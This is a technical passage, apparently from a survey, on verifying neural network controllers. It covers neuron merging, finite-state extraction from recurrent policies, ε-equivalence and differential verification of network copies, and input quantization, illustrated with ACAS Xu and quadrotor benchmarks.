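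Reusing a merged controller is harder in a closed loop because the set of inputs changes at every step. Ladner and Althoff tested reuse on the quadrotor benchmark, where the vehicle settles at a target altitude. Four seconds into the flight, the program enlarged the current reachable set by a factor of 1.5 and built a merged controller for the enlarged set. That controller was valid for 60 per cent of the remaining control steps, and the program used the original controller for the rest. The reachable set was only slightly larger than without merging. A manoeuvre such as sudden braking would probably allow less reuse, because the speeds and distances keep changing.

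Merging too many neurons makes the output bounds too loose to prove any useful property. An earlier method, which replaces the weights of merged neurons with intervals, can reduce an ACAS Xu network to 10 neurons, but Ladner and Althoff point out that the resulting output sets have radii of up to 10¹⁷. Interval networks can still work at an appropriate size, and Prabhakar's *Abstractions for Scalable Verification of AI-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* describes algorithms that search for a small one that is still precise enough to prove the closed loop safe.

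Two papers build on Ladner and Althoff's construction. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) makes the verifier produce a formal proof of its result, including a proof that the merged network over-approximates the original. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses merging to explain classifications. If fixing certain input features guarantees the merged network's answer, it also guarantees the original's.

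### Controllers with memory

A car that measures its position but not its speed can estimate the speed only by comparing successive measurements, so its controller needs a memory. A *recurrent* network's memory is a list of numbers that it updates at every step and uses to choose its action. These numbers are part of the closed loop's state, so a network with 32 memory units adds 32 continuous variables to the problem, more than twice as many as the largest plants in the annual competition have.

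Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, convert such a controller into a *Moore machine*, a finite diagram in which each state has a fixed action and each observation determines the next state. The method has five steps:

1. Run the trained network and record its memory and the features it extracts from its inputs.
2. Train two small networks, one for the memory and one for the features. Each compresses its input into a code whose entries are −1, 0 or 1 and then reconstructs the input from the code.
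3. Insert both into the original network, so that its memory and features pass through the codes. If performance drops, retrain the combined network to imitate the original.
4. Run the combined network and record, for every memory code and observation code that occur together, which memory code comes next.
5. Merge equivalent memory codes with a standard minimisation algorithm for finite machines.

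Koul and colleagues first tested the method on problems with known answers. In three artificial environments with four settings each, it recovered the smallest correct machine in 11 of 12 cases. It also recovered the known machines for six of seven standard problems in which a network must accept or reject strings of zeros and ones.

Koul and colleagues then applied their method to six Atari games. The machine for Pong has only three states, one for each action, and achieves the maximum score of 21. Its next state depends only on the current observation, so they concluded that the controller doesn't need its memory. In Bowling and Freeway, the machine has a single observation symbol, so it plays a fixed sequence of actions regardless of what is on the screen.

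The machines lost points in two games, with the best score falling from 773 to 423 in Breakout and from 1,820 to 1,430 in Space Invaders. Koul and colleagues traced the loss to rare situations that the codes reproduced poorly. In Breakout, for example, the player must press the fire button to continue after clearing the first board, but the machine never presses it. As with the learned models in the previous section, average error can be low even when there is a serious mistake in a rare state.

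### What an extracted machine explains

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) found in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* that the final merging step can make a machine harder to understand. In the small machines for Pong and Bowling, a single state corresponds to screens that a person would consider completely unrelated. They therefore studied the machine before merging and looked for *decision points*, states where the next state depends on the observation. The table gives some of their results.

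| Task | States before merging | Decision points before | States after merging | Decision points after | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 383 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 21 and 21 |
| Boxing | 1,274 | 0 | 19 | 19 | 100 and 100 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 7 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 500 and 500 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 1,389 | 249 | 19 | 19 | 205 and 147 |

Before merging, the Pong machine goes through a fixed sequence of states whatever it observes. After merging, every state is a decision point. The merged machine can use observations instead of keeping count because the recordings contain almost as many observation symbols (369) as states, so each observation nearly identifies the current step. Both machines fit the same recordings, even though the original suggests that the controller needs no observations and the merged one suggests that it needs no memory.

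We can't tell from the recordings which description is right because they lack most combinations of state and observation. Suppose one state is recorded only with observation A and another only with observation C. If the two states have the same action, the algorithm may merge them even though the network would treat them differently under observation B. The merged machine is equivalent to the recorded one only on the combinations in the recordings.

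The spacecraft task shows that this can affect performance. Its conditions vary randomly, so new runs produce combinations that are not in the recordings, and the score fell from 205 to 147 after merging. Some of the drop may be chance, but a truly equivalent machine would have the same average score.

Danesh and colleagues also tested whether decision points matter by removing branches one at a time and checking the score. In all seven Atari games they studied, they could remove every branch without lowering the score, which left a fixed sequence of actions. A fixed sequence could succeed because these games were deterministic. One of the Pong machines chose between branches according to a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds, but a single branch won every round. On the spacecraft task, 230 of the 249 decision points remained, which suggests that the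 controller relies on its observations there.

An extracted machine can show how a controller behaved in the recorded runs, and pruning can test whether its observations affected the score. But neither paper proves that the machine is equivalent to the original network. The codes lose information, and the transition table covers only the recorded transitions.

For small codes, an engineer could remove the second gap by computing the whole table. With four entries in each code, there are 3⁴ = 81 possible memory codes and 81 observation codes, or 6,561 combinations. A program can run the coded network on every combination, and the resulting machine is exactly equivalent to that network. The engineer would have to deploy the coded network instead of the original, and the verifier would still have to determine which observation codes can occur in each region of the plant's state space. Koul and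 colleagues used codes of 64 and 100 entries for Atari, which give about 10⁷⁸ combinations, far too many to check.

Other ways of dividing up the memory have the same difficulty. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises extraction methods of this kind as limited to small networks, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of memory units. Splitting the range of each of 32 units in half gives over 4 billion cells.

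*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits a finite controller directly to the recurrent network's decisions in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), where the controller receives observations instead of the full state. The method records sequences of observations and actions, then constructs a finite controller that matches the network's decisions on those sequences as closely as possible. One version uses an existing automata-learning algorithm, and another trains an additional recurrent network that encodes the memory. A model checker can analyse the finite controller together with a known finite model of the environment. As with a distilled policy, any resulting guarantee applies only to the finite controller.

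## Replacing a controller with a smaller approximate copy

Merging equivalent neurons keeps the structure of the original network. An engineer can instead train a much smaller network to imitate the original's outputs, then bound how far the two can differ. A verifier can check the small copy and transfer the result to the original. Or the engineer can install the copy in a vehicle with little memory and transfer a proof about the original to the copy.

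### Two kinds of equivalence between networks

Let f be the original network and g the copy. They are *ε-equivalent* on a set of inputs X if f(x) and g(x) differ by at most ε for every x in X. For networks with several outputs, the difference here means the largest difference in any single output. (Some tools add the differences up instead.)

*Verifying Equivalence Properties of Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Functions* (Kleine Büning, Kern and Sinz, 2020) introduced *top-k equivalence* for networks that score several options and choose the one with the highest score. On every input in X, the original's first choice must be among the copy's k highest-scoring options. If k = 1, the two networks make the same choice on all of these inputs.

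A copy's outputs can be close to the original's without the copy always making the same choice, and vice versa. Suppose the original scores "left" at 0.50 and "right" at 0.49, while the copy scores them at 0.49 and 0.50. The scores differ by only 0.01, but the networks steer in opposite directions. Conversely, a copy that multiplies every score by 100 always makes the same choice as the original, but it turns a score of 1 into 100, a difference of 99.

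If the original controller's best score exceeds every other score by more than 2ε, an ε-equivalent copy makes the same choice, because the best score can fall by at most ε and any other score can rise by at most ε.

A controller that outputs an acceleration needs ε-equivalence, and one that picks an advisory needs top-1 equivalence. Top-2 equivalence is little use for control, since a vehicle carries out only the first choice. It also isn't transitive, so a copy of a copy may not be top-2 equivalent to the original. If three networks rank three options in the orders abc, bac and cba, each network's first choice is in the next one's top two, but the first network's first choice is last in the third network's ranking.

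### Subtracting one network from the other

To compute ε, Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, combine the two networks into one:

1. Send the same input to both networks.
2. Run them side by side, with no connections between them. If the copy has fewer layers, add layers that pass its values on unchanged.
3. Add a final layer that subtracts the copy's outputs from the original's.

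The result is an ordinary network that computes f(x) − g(x). A standard verifier can bound its output over X, and the largest possible size of that output is ε.

For example, let f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) and g(x) = 1.5 ReLU(x), with x between 0 and 2. The difference f(x) − g(x) falls from 0 at x = 0 to −0.5 at x = 1 and returns to 0 at x = 2, so ε is 0.5. Both networks have outputs between 0 and 3, so a program that bounded them separately could only conclude that they differ by at most 3.

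One of the paper's printed definitions gives that looser figure. It compares every output of one network with every output of the other, even when their inputs differ, so two identical copies of f would be 3 apart. The formula that Xiang and Shao then compute compares outputs for the same input and gives the correct 0.5.

Once ε is known, the verifier enlarges the set of forbidden outputs by ε, as it did for approximately equivalent states, and checks that no input makes the copy produce an output in the enlarged set.

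### The test on ACAS Xu

Xiang and Shao tried this on 27 of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. They replaced the six layers of 50 neurons with two layers of 10 and checked one of Katz and colleagues' properties, which requires that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. The table shows some of the networks. The first index stands for the previous advisory and the second for the time until vertical separation is lost.

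| Network | ε | Time, original | Time, copy | Result from the copy | Result from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,6 | 0.0013 | 12.2 s | 0.28 s | safe | safe |
| 3,3 | 0.0254 | 94.1 s | 0.20 s | safe | safe |
| 1,3 | 0.0369 | 185.9 s | 0.66 s | undecided | safe |
| 1,2 | 0.0890 | 504.1 s | 0.26 s | undecided | safe |
| 2,1 | 0.1838 | 151.4 s | 1.30 s | undecided | safe |
| 1,7 | 0.0018 | 3.2 s | 0.74 s | undecided | unsafe |

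Xiang and Shao used the copies to prove 18 networks safe, but nine remained undecided. Six of those nine are safe, and the other three, which Katz and colleagues had left out of their 42, violate the property. A copy could also show a violation if its output lay far enough inside the forbidden set, but Xiang and Shao used the copies only to prove safety.

Every copy that succeeded has an ε of at most 0.0254, and every copy that failed on a safe network has an ε of at least 0.0369. The copies could not decide the five networks that took longest to verify, which is where they would have helped most.

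Checking all 27 original networks took 2,238 seconds, and checking all 27 copies took 13. But nine networks were still undecided after their copies were checked, and checking the originals of those nine takes another 1,792 seconds. Getting an answer for every network therefore takes about 1,805 seconds, a saving of 19 per cent.

### What it costs to compute ε

Even that figure is too favourable, because the reported times cover only the safety checks. Xiang and Shao do not report how long it takes to compute ε, which requires bounding a network that contains the whole original as well as the copy.

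In the worst case, computing ε is as hard as verifying the original controller. If the copy always outputs zero, then ε is the largest output of the original, and finding that is an ordinary verification problem. In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and Janzen (2025) note that finding a violation of ε-equivalence is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and they prove the same for top-1 equivalence. Rough bounds are faster to compute, but they give a larger ε and leave more networks undecided. A copy therefore offers no general advantage for a single check, but it can save time when one value of ε serves many checks, such as several properties on the same inputs or hundreds of steps of a closed loop.

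Mathiesen and colleagues trained a much larger network, with five layers of 1,024 neurons, to model the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaotic motion with three variables. They then trained a copy with five layers of 128 neurons on the large network's outputs. This reduced the number of parameters by 98.4 per cent, from 4.2 million to 67,000.

The comparison between the two networks used the box-splitting method described earlier, with the large network in place of the plant's equations. Certifying ε = 0.6 took 3.5 million boxes and 89 hours and 13 minutes on a desktop computer. The large network models a plant, but the calculation would be the same for a controller. The network also has only three inputs, which makes it a favourable case for box splitting.

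### Comparing networks layer by layer

The subtraction in Xiang and Shao's construction comes only at the end, after the errors in bounding each network have built up. *Differential verification*, which Paulsen and colleagues introduced in 2020, bounds the difference at every layer. Suppose the two networks have values x and y after some layer, and the next layer multiplies them by the weights W₁ and W₂. The new difference is

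W₁x − W₂y = W₁(x − y) + (W₁ − W₂)y,

plus any difference in the biases. The first term carries the existing difference forward and the second adds the effect of the changed weights. If the weights are almost the same, both terms stay small.

If a neuron has weight 2 in the original and 1.99 in the copy, and its input is between −10 and 10, the two weighted sums differ by at most 0.1. A ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so the outputs also differ by at most 0.1. But a program that bounds each ReLU separately between parallel straight lines leaves each output uncertain by about 10, so it can only show that the outputs differ by at most about 10.

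Teuber and colleagues implemented this idea in a tool called VeryDiff and tested it on ACAS Xu networks and handwritten-digit classifiers. The copies were made by *pruning*, which removes parts of a network, and some were then trained further. The table compares VeryDiff with an earlier equivalence checker, NNEquiv, and two general verifiers.

| Tool | ACAS Xu: proofs | ACAS Xu: violations found | Digits: proofs | Digits: violations found |
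|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | 352 | 62 |
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 175 | 110 |
| Marabou | 110 | 109 | 10 | 24 |
| NNEquiv | 37 | 142 | 0 | 103 |

VeryDiff was typically 15 times as fast as alpha-beta-CROWN on the ACAS Xu queries that both tools solved. On the digit networks, VeryDiff proved about 15 times as many cases with the differential bounds as without them, but it was worse than alpha-beta-CROWN at finding violations. Teuber and colleagues attribute this to alpha-beta-CROWN's stronger search for counterexamples.

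The method compares the two networks layer by layer, so they need the same number of layers. Teuber and colleagues warn that its advantage may shrink as the networks' weights become less similar. It therefore suits a pruned or lightly retrained controller but offers little for a copy like Xiang and Shao's, which has two layers instead of six and weights trained from scratch.

### Restricting the comparison to clusters

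Two networks trained on the same data usually agree near that data but can disagree widely elsewhere. When Kleine Büning and colleagues compared digit classifiers over all possible images, their solver found a violating image within a minute every time. One of these images was noise that no user would submit.

They therefore restricted the comparison to regions around the training data. An algorithm grouped the training images into single-label clusters, and they took the five densest, which had 66 to 91 images each. For each cluster, they searched for the violation closest to its centre. The two networks are equivalent, up to a small numerical tolerance, at every point closer to the centre than that violation.

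The search uses a *mixed-integer linear program*, which optimises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints, with some variables limited to whole numbers. Each ReLU has a variable that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it isn't. For an original network with hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons, a typical top-1 search took 1 to 30 minutes. Top-2 searches often reached the three-hour limit and gave only upper and lower bounds on the distance.

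Removing up to half of the weights hardly changed the distances, but removing 80 or 90 per cent reduced them sharply. A copy with 36 neurons in three layers of 12 had smaller regions of agreement on some clusters than copies with the same number of neurons in one or two layers.

This leaves almost the entire input space unproved. In one cluster, a network with only 20 per cent of its weights removed misread a recognisable zero as a six. That image was within 13.6 of the cluster's centre, measured by summing the changes to all 64 pixels, each on a scale from 0 to 16. Even a region with twice that radius would fill only about 10⁻⁵⁵ of the space of possible images.

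For digit images, most of the input space outside the clusters is noise, so leaving it unverified may not matter. A controller's actions, however, help determine its next input. A gust of wind or an unusual manoeuvre can also take a vehicle to a state far from any training data, where a guarantee limited to the clusters doesn't apply. The verifier would have to prove that the closed loop never leaves the clusters, which is itself a reachability problem.

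### Restricting the comparison to confident choices

Teuber and colleagues select inputs by the original network's confidence instead. Many classifiers turn their scores z₁, …, zₙ into confidences with the *softmax* function, which gives option i the value e^zᵢ divided by the sum of e^zⱼ over all options, so the confidences are positive and add up to 1. A copy is *δ-top-1 equivalent* to the original if it makes the same choice on every input where the original's confidence in its choice is at least δ.

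If the original chooses an option with confidence δ, that option's raw score exceeds every other by at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)), which is ln 9, or about 2.2, for δ = 0.9. By the link given earlier between the two properties, any copy whose scores are within 1.1 of the original's must make the same choice. The required lead also explains why differential verification helps here but not with ordinary top-1 equivalence. Without it, two options can be tied in the original, and the slightest difference in the copy can change the choice.

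The condition on the lead is slightly too broad when there are more than two options. With five options and δ = 0.9, it admits some inputs with a confidence of only 0.69. This is safe because the verifier must then prove agreement on more inputs than necessary, but a disagreement on one of the extra inputs can make the proof fail.

The main test used networks that classify particle jets at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where small networks are valuable because decisions have to be fast. VeryDiff proved 77 cases and alpha-beta-CROWN proved 18. Some of these guarantees cover very little. For three networks, both tools succeeded only at δ = 0.9999999, which requires a lead of about 16 in the raw scores.

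The equivalence proof doesn't cover any input on which the original's confidence is below δ. For a controller, these inputs include the boundaries between actions, where two options have nearly equal scores. An aircraft whose advisory changes from "weak left" to "clear of conflict" usually passes close to such a boundary, so a proof about the whole encounter has to allow for either advisory there. An equivalent copy also repeats any mistake the original makes with high confidence.

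### Using the copy in a closed loop

A second paper, *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems* (Xiang and Shao, 2023), puts the copy into a closed loop. At each control step, the program computes the set of commands the copy can give, enlarges it to include every command the original might give, and passes the result to the plant. The program computes the output gap ε once, in advance, and uses it at every step.

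The test used a version of the car-following benchmark in which the network updates its command every 0.01 seconds. The lead car brakes, and the follower has to keep its distance for three seconds, or 300 steps. A copy with two layers of five neurons each replaced the original network, which had five layers of 20. With an output gap of 1.0234, the reachability computation took 1.1 seconds instead of 12.4, again excluding the time to compute the gap.

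However, the paper's formula and algorithm both extend the copy's commands by ε/2 in each direction, when the correct amount is ε. For example, if the original always commands 1 and the copy always commands 0, then ε is 1, but the extended set runs only from −0.5 to 0.5 and misses the original's command. The published calculation therefore doesn't prove that the follower is safe.

The conclusion probably still holds after the correction. The missing half allows an extra 0.51 metres per second squared in the follower's acceleration command. If the controller did nothing to counteract it, this would reduce the safety margin by about 3.5 metres in three seconds, but the follower starts more than 30 metres beyond the required distance.

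The gap also holds only for the inputs over which the program computed it. A sound version must check at every step that the loop's inputs are still in that set, but the printed algorithm omits this check. For a network this small, the copy may also no longer save time. The 2026 competition tools verified a similar benchmark on the original network within a few seconds, although with only 50 control steps.

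### From an output gap to a gap between trajectories

An engineer who retrains a controller may want to reuse the old safety proof. As with approximate bisimulation, the proof applies to the new controller for k steps if the old closed loop stays at least a distance α from every unsafe state and the new closed loop's trajectories stay closer than α to the old ones.

ε-equivalence alone doesn't give such a bound. Both networks get the same input in the first step, but their commands differ slightly, so they get different inputs in the second. Habeeb and colleagues therefore define a stronger property. Two networks are *(L, ε)-conformant* if their outputs differ by at most Lδ + ε whenever their inputs differ by δ. Setting δ to zero gives ε-equivalence. In the other direction, two ε-equivalent networks are (L, ε)-conformant if one of them has Lipschitz constant L.

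The check also combines the two networks into one, but each network keeps its own input, which doubles the number of input variables. The combined network outputs the distance between the two networks' inputs and the distance between their outputs, and a standard verifier looks for a pair of inputs that violates the inequality. Each check took less than a second for eight pairs of networks from the vertical counterpart of ACAS Xu, which has three inputs.

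For a linear plant x′ = Ax + Bu, the distance between the two loops follows the error recursion from the section on approximate equivalence. Each step multiplies the distance by at most ‖A‖ + ‖B‖L and adds at most ‖B‖ε, where ‖A‖ and ‖B‖ are the most the plant can amplify a difference in state and in command, respectively.

Habeeb and colleagues applied this to a simulated rocket that starts at height 60 and speed 40 and must land gently. They also used a modified plant that is physically unrealistic, because height and speed shrink by a fifth at every step even without thrust. The table gives the bounds for L = 1 and ε = 2.

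| Plant | Growth factor | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket | 1.101 | 3.2 | about 30,000 | no bound |
| Modified plant | 0.901 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

A step lasts a thousandth of a second, so the bound for the rocket becomes useless within a tenth of a second. In the simulations, the trajectories were always closer together than the bound. The same two networks can satisfy the definition with a smaller L if ε is larger, and in one experiment the smallest L gave the tightest bounds. But a smaller L can't stop the rocket's bound from growing, since ‖A‖ alone is 1.001.

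The bound is so loose because it does not account for the direction of the controller's response. Suppose the earlier plant x′ = x + u has the controller u = −x/2, and a copy of the controller outputs 0.01 more. The feedback halves any difference in state at every step, so the two trajectories never differ by more than 0.02. The conformance bound adds the strength of the feedback to that of the plant, which gives a growth factor of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. After 50 steps it allows a difference of about 13 million. The bound gets looser as the feedback gets stronger, because stronger feedback means a larger L.

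A better bound applies the recursion to the whole original closed loop, which has Lipschitz constant 0.5 in this example. Replacing the network adds an error of at most ‖B‖ε per step. This error depends on the difference between the two networks' outputs on the same input, so ordinary ε-equivalence is enough. The distance then never exceeds ‖B‖ε/(1 − 0.5), which is the correct 0.02. This bound requires a proof that trajectories of the original loop move closer together, such as those that Wang and colleagues compute for linear plants.

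Controllers that choose between advisories need different treatment. A small difference between the copy's scores and the original's either leaves the action unchanged or changes it completely, for example from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. A verifier can handle this by following every advisory whose score in the copy is within 2ε of the best, because the original's choice must be among them. The number of cases can multiply at each step where several advisories qualify.

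Another option is to copy a controller that tolerates errors by design. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) starts from a conventional controller that computes each command by optimising a predicted trajectory. The controller's safety and stability guarantees also apply to a neural network whose commands differ from the controller's by at most ε = 3. In 100 simulated runs of 15 seconds, the network's error stayed below this limit, no run violated a constraint, and the network computed its commands much faster than the original. The guarantee requires the limit to hold in every state the loop can reach, so the error bound must still be certified over that whole region.

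## Rounding a controller's inputs to a finite set of representatives

A small copy of a controller still accepts infinitely many inputs, so a verifier has to reason about whole sets of them. Rounding each measurement to one of finitely many representatives before the network runs avoids this.

### Three kinds of input restriction

"Restricting the inputs" can mean shrinking the operating range, testing the network on sample points, or rounding every input to one of a finite set of representatives before the network runs. Only rounding makes a finite check exact, because the network then receives no inputs other than the representatives.

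Shrinking a controller's operating range usually makes safety easier to prove, but the smaller range still contains infinitely many inputs, and the proof doesn't apply outside it. In the annual competition, CORA proved the pole on a cart safe only after the starting ranges were cut to 40 per cent. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, found collisions in the ACAS Xu closed loop, but could prove a version with rounded inputs safe under stricter assumptions about the aircraft's own speed.

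Testing on sample points changes neither the input range nor the network. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an entrant, SobolBox, that works this way. It spreads sample points evenly over the permitted inputs, uses local optimisation to push the outputs to their extremes, and compares those extremes with the property. Any violation it finds is real. If it finds none, its developer calls the verdict high-confidence but unsound, because a violation may lie between the samples.

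Rounding, or *input quantization*, changes the controller itself. Suppose a car's network commands braking at gaps of 60.0 and 60.5 metres but acceleration in a narrow spike at 60.2. A test at every half metre misses the spike, and the car accelerates whenever the gap is 60.2 metres. If the car instead rounds each gap to the nearest half metre before running the network, the network never receives an input in the spike. A gap of 60.2 metres becomes 60.0, and the car brakes.

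The engineer runs the same network on the same points whether or not the car rounds its inputs. With rounding, these runs are a proof rather than only a test, because the network never receives an input that the engineer hasn't checked.

Engineers also use "quantization" to mean storing a network's weights and intermediate values at low precision. Bak and Tran point out that input quantization is a separate step before the network and leaves the arithmetic inside it unchanged. The difference matters because verifying networks with low-precision arithmetic is PSPACE-hard, according to *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (2025), and most computer scientists believe PSPACE-hard problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

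### Checking every representative

Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, define the rounded controller as

f_q(x) = f(q(x)),

where f is the network and q is a rounding function whose values all belong to a finite set S. They round each input variable separately. If the representatives are evenly spaced, with step s and offset b, then q(x) = s · round((x − b)/s) + b. With a step of 9 degrees and no offset, for example, an angle of 20 degrees becomes 18. If the spacing is uneven, q picks the nearest value from a list.

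An open-loop property has the form "whenever the input x meets condition P, the output meets condition R". To check it, a program collects the representatives of all the inputs that meet P,

S_P = {q(x) : x meets P},

and runs the network on each of them. The result is exact in both directions:

- If every output meets R, the property holds. Any input x that meets P rounds to some representative in S_P, and the controller's output for x is the network's output for that representative.
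- If some output violates R, the violation is real, because at least one input that meets P rounds to that representative.

S_P can include representatives that don't meet P. Suppose the property requires braking at every gap below 50.3 metres, and the car rounds each gap to the nearest half metre. A gap of 50.28 metres becomes 50.5, so the program has to check 50.5 as well.

The argument also assumes that R concerns only the output. If the required braking depends on the exact gap, the program has to check each output against the strictest requirement in the cell, because the controller gives the same command throughout it.

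The number of runs depends only on the grid, so a larger network makes each run slower but doesn't add more runs. With a conventional verifier, each extra ReLU may double the number of sign patterns to check. The method also doesn't use the network's internals, so it works for any deterministic controller, including types of network that no existing verifier supports.

Jia and Rinard add that input quantization lets an engineer run the check on the same software that the vehicle will use, so the check accounts for rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic. Many verifiers don't model these errors accurately, so their results may not hold for the software in the vehicle. Katz and colleagues' program, for instance, occasionally reported violations that didn't exist.

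### The test on collision avoidance networks

Jia and Rinard tested the method on networks that they trained themselves. The developers of the original ACAS Xu networks could not share their training data for regulatory reasons, and suggested generating new tables with an open-source program. Jia and Rinard extended that program to all five network inputs and trained two networks for one of the combinations, in which the previous advisory is weak right and the aircraft lose vertical separation in five seconds. They rounded the inputs to the points of the table:

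- 32 unevenly spaced distances from 0 to 56,000 feet
- 41 angles to the intruder, 9 degrees apart
- 41 relative headings, also 9 degrees apart
- four speeds for each aircraft: 50, 100, 150 and 200 feet per second

This gives 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 points. Jia and Rinard compared the method with ReluVal, a 2018 verifier that analyses the network's internal computation.

| | Small network | Large network |
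|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 5 layers of 50 neurons | 7 layers of 100 neurons |
| Same advisory as the table | 96.87% of points | 98.54% of points |
| ReluVal, one property | 0.622 s | 171 s |
| Rounded inputs, one property | 0.002 s | 0.002 s |
| Rounded inputs, all 860,672 points | 0.384 s | 0.866 s |

ReluVal took 275 times as long on the large network as on the small one, while running the network on every grid point took only a little over twice as long. A program can also reuse the outputs from these runs to check any number of properties. In use, the rounding step slows the network by about 2 per cent.

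For the single property, enumeration is about 86,000 times faster than ReluVal on the large network and about 300 times faster on the small one. But enumeration checks only the rounded controller, while ReluVal checks the original network on every input in the region, including those between grid points. ReluVal is also an old tool, and CORA took about seven seconds on average for one property of the original ACAS Xu networks, even without merging neurons.

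The property requires "strong left" when an intruder is 2,000 to 7,000 feet away, 8 to 23 degrees to the right and heading the opposite way. (In the results, Jia and Rinard give "weak right" as the required advisory, presumably by mistake.) They checked only the 60 grid points inside this region. They did not test the other standard properties, whose input ranges go beyond the grid. One applies only when the aircraft's own speed is at least 1,145 feet per second.

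The 60 points are not quite enough. The region extends to 22.9 degrees. Angles above 22.5 degrees round to 27, so S_P, as the paper defines it, includes the points at 27 degrees even though they lie outside the region. The 60 points consist of 30 at 9 degrees and 30 at 18 degrees, so a complete check needs at least 30 more. Checking those would take almost no time, but without them the proof does not cover angles between 22.5 and 22.9 degrees.

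Rounding does not change the agreement figures in the table, because every grid point rounds to itself. The figures are averages over the whole grid, so agreement on turns may be lower, as Boniol and colleagues found for the original networks. Between grid points, the rounded controller works like a lookup table that uses the nearest entry. Jia and Rinard consider this acceptable because such a table had performed well in Julian and colleagues' simulations.

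In those simulations, however, the network did better than the table. Rounding its inputs to the same grid gives up that advantage but still saves storage, since the table for one combination has 4.3 million scores and the large network has about 62,000 parameters. Jia and Rinard suggest that a finer grid could recover some accuracy. Doubling the number of values for every input would give 32 times as many points, about 28 million, which the large network could process in about half a minute.

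The number of inputs limits the method much more than the size of the network. The large network took about a microsecond per point. At that speed, with 100 values per input, a controller with three inputs takes one second to check, one with five inputs takes nearly three hours, and one with 12 inputs takes about 30 billion years. Stony Brook University's *CAREER* project, which runs from 2023 to 2028, studies how to balance checking time against how closely the rounded controller matches the original.

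### What the check implies about the original network

If the engineer deploys the original network, checking its outputs at the representatives proves something about the inputs in between only if a Lipschitz constant limits how fast the outputs can change.

With every input variable scaled to run from 0 to 1, the distance between two inputs is the largest difference in any one variable. The *cell radius* r is the greatest distance from the representative to any point in its cell. If each score has Lipschitz constant L, it differs by at most L · r between the representative and any other point in the cell. As with an ε-equivalent copy, the chosen action is therefore certain to be the same throughout the cell only if its lead at the representative exceeds twice that amount, 2L · r.

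With L = 50 and r = 0.01, each score can move by 0.5, so the lead has to exceed 1.0. Here are two cases:

- At one representative, "strong left" has a score of 3.2 and the runner-up has 1.9, a lead of 1.3. Anywhere in the cell, "strong left" scores at least 2.7 and the runner-up at most 2.4, so the original network always chooses "strong left".
- At another, the scores are 3.2 and 2.6, a lead of only 0.6. Elsewhere in the cell, "strong left" could fall to 2.7 and the runner-up could rise to 3.1. The network may choose differently there, so the check gives no verdict.

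In the second case, the program can split the cell. Halving the radius reduces the required lead to 0.5, but with five inputs it replaces one cell with 32, and each new representative must have a sufficient lead. Where the network switches between two actions, the lead is zero, so some cell will fail however small the cells are.

Many safety properties don't require us to know which output scores highest, though. Suppose the network must not output "clear of conflict", and the scores at a representative are 3.2 for "strong left", 3.1 for "weak left" and 1.5 for "clear of conflict". "Strong left" leads "clear of conflict" by 1.7, so one of the turns scores highest at every point in the cell, even though we can't tell which.

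Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved a similar condition for image classifiers in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, and the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) restates it. Their condition uses a single Lipschitz constant for the whole list of scores and measures the change in the list by Euclidean distance. If that distance is at most 0.5, the difference between any two scores changes by at most √2 × 0.5, or about 0.71, so a top score that leads by 0.71 stays on top.

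A good value for L is hard to find. Tsuzuku and colleagues multiply bounds for the separate layers, which is fast but pessimistic. For a network with ordinary training, their bound was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find. If the true constant is 50 and the computed one is 2,000, the required lead rises from 1 to 40. Tsuzuku and colleagues reduce this problem by training networks to have large leads relative to their Lipschitz constants. Computing L also requires the network's weights, so a proof about the original network loses the main convenience of enumeration, which is that it can be done without them.

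Jia and Rinard's grid is much too coarse for this argument. Its speeds are 50 feet per second apart over a range of 150, so the cell radius is at least 25/150, or about 0.17. With L = 50, the lead would have to exceed 16.7. A grid with a radius of 0.01 needs 50 cells per input, or 50⁵ ≈ 313 million in total, which would take about five minutes at a microsecond per cell.

For a controller that outputs a number, such as an acceleration, the outputs of the original and rounded controllers differ by at most L · r on any input, which is 0.5 with the same values. The rounded controller is therefore an ε-equivalent copy of the original with ε = L · r, so the methods for transferring proofs between a network and its copy also apply to it.

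### What rounding costs in performance

If the machine runs the rounded controller, verifying it requires no Lipschitz constant, but the controller must still work well. Theory suggests that fine rounding does little harm. *Near Optimal Finite Model POMDP Approximation of Controlled Diffusion with Partial Information* (2026) bounds the loss from rounding noisy observations over a fixed period, and the bound shrinks to zero as the widest cell's width does. The proof assumes that the probability density of the observations changes at a limited rate, which rules out an exact sensor. The result also doesn't specify how many rounded values a particular robot needs.

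In *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware*, Kresse and Lampert (2025) tested input rounding on five simulated walking and running robots. Their controllers round each input to b bits, giving 2ᵇ possible values, and also use low-precision arithmetic internally. For each robot, they first chose the lowest internal precision and the smallest network that still performed well, then reduced the number of input bits. They counted a rounded controller as matching the full-precision one if its average reward over ten training runs was within one standard deviation of the full-precision average.

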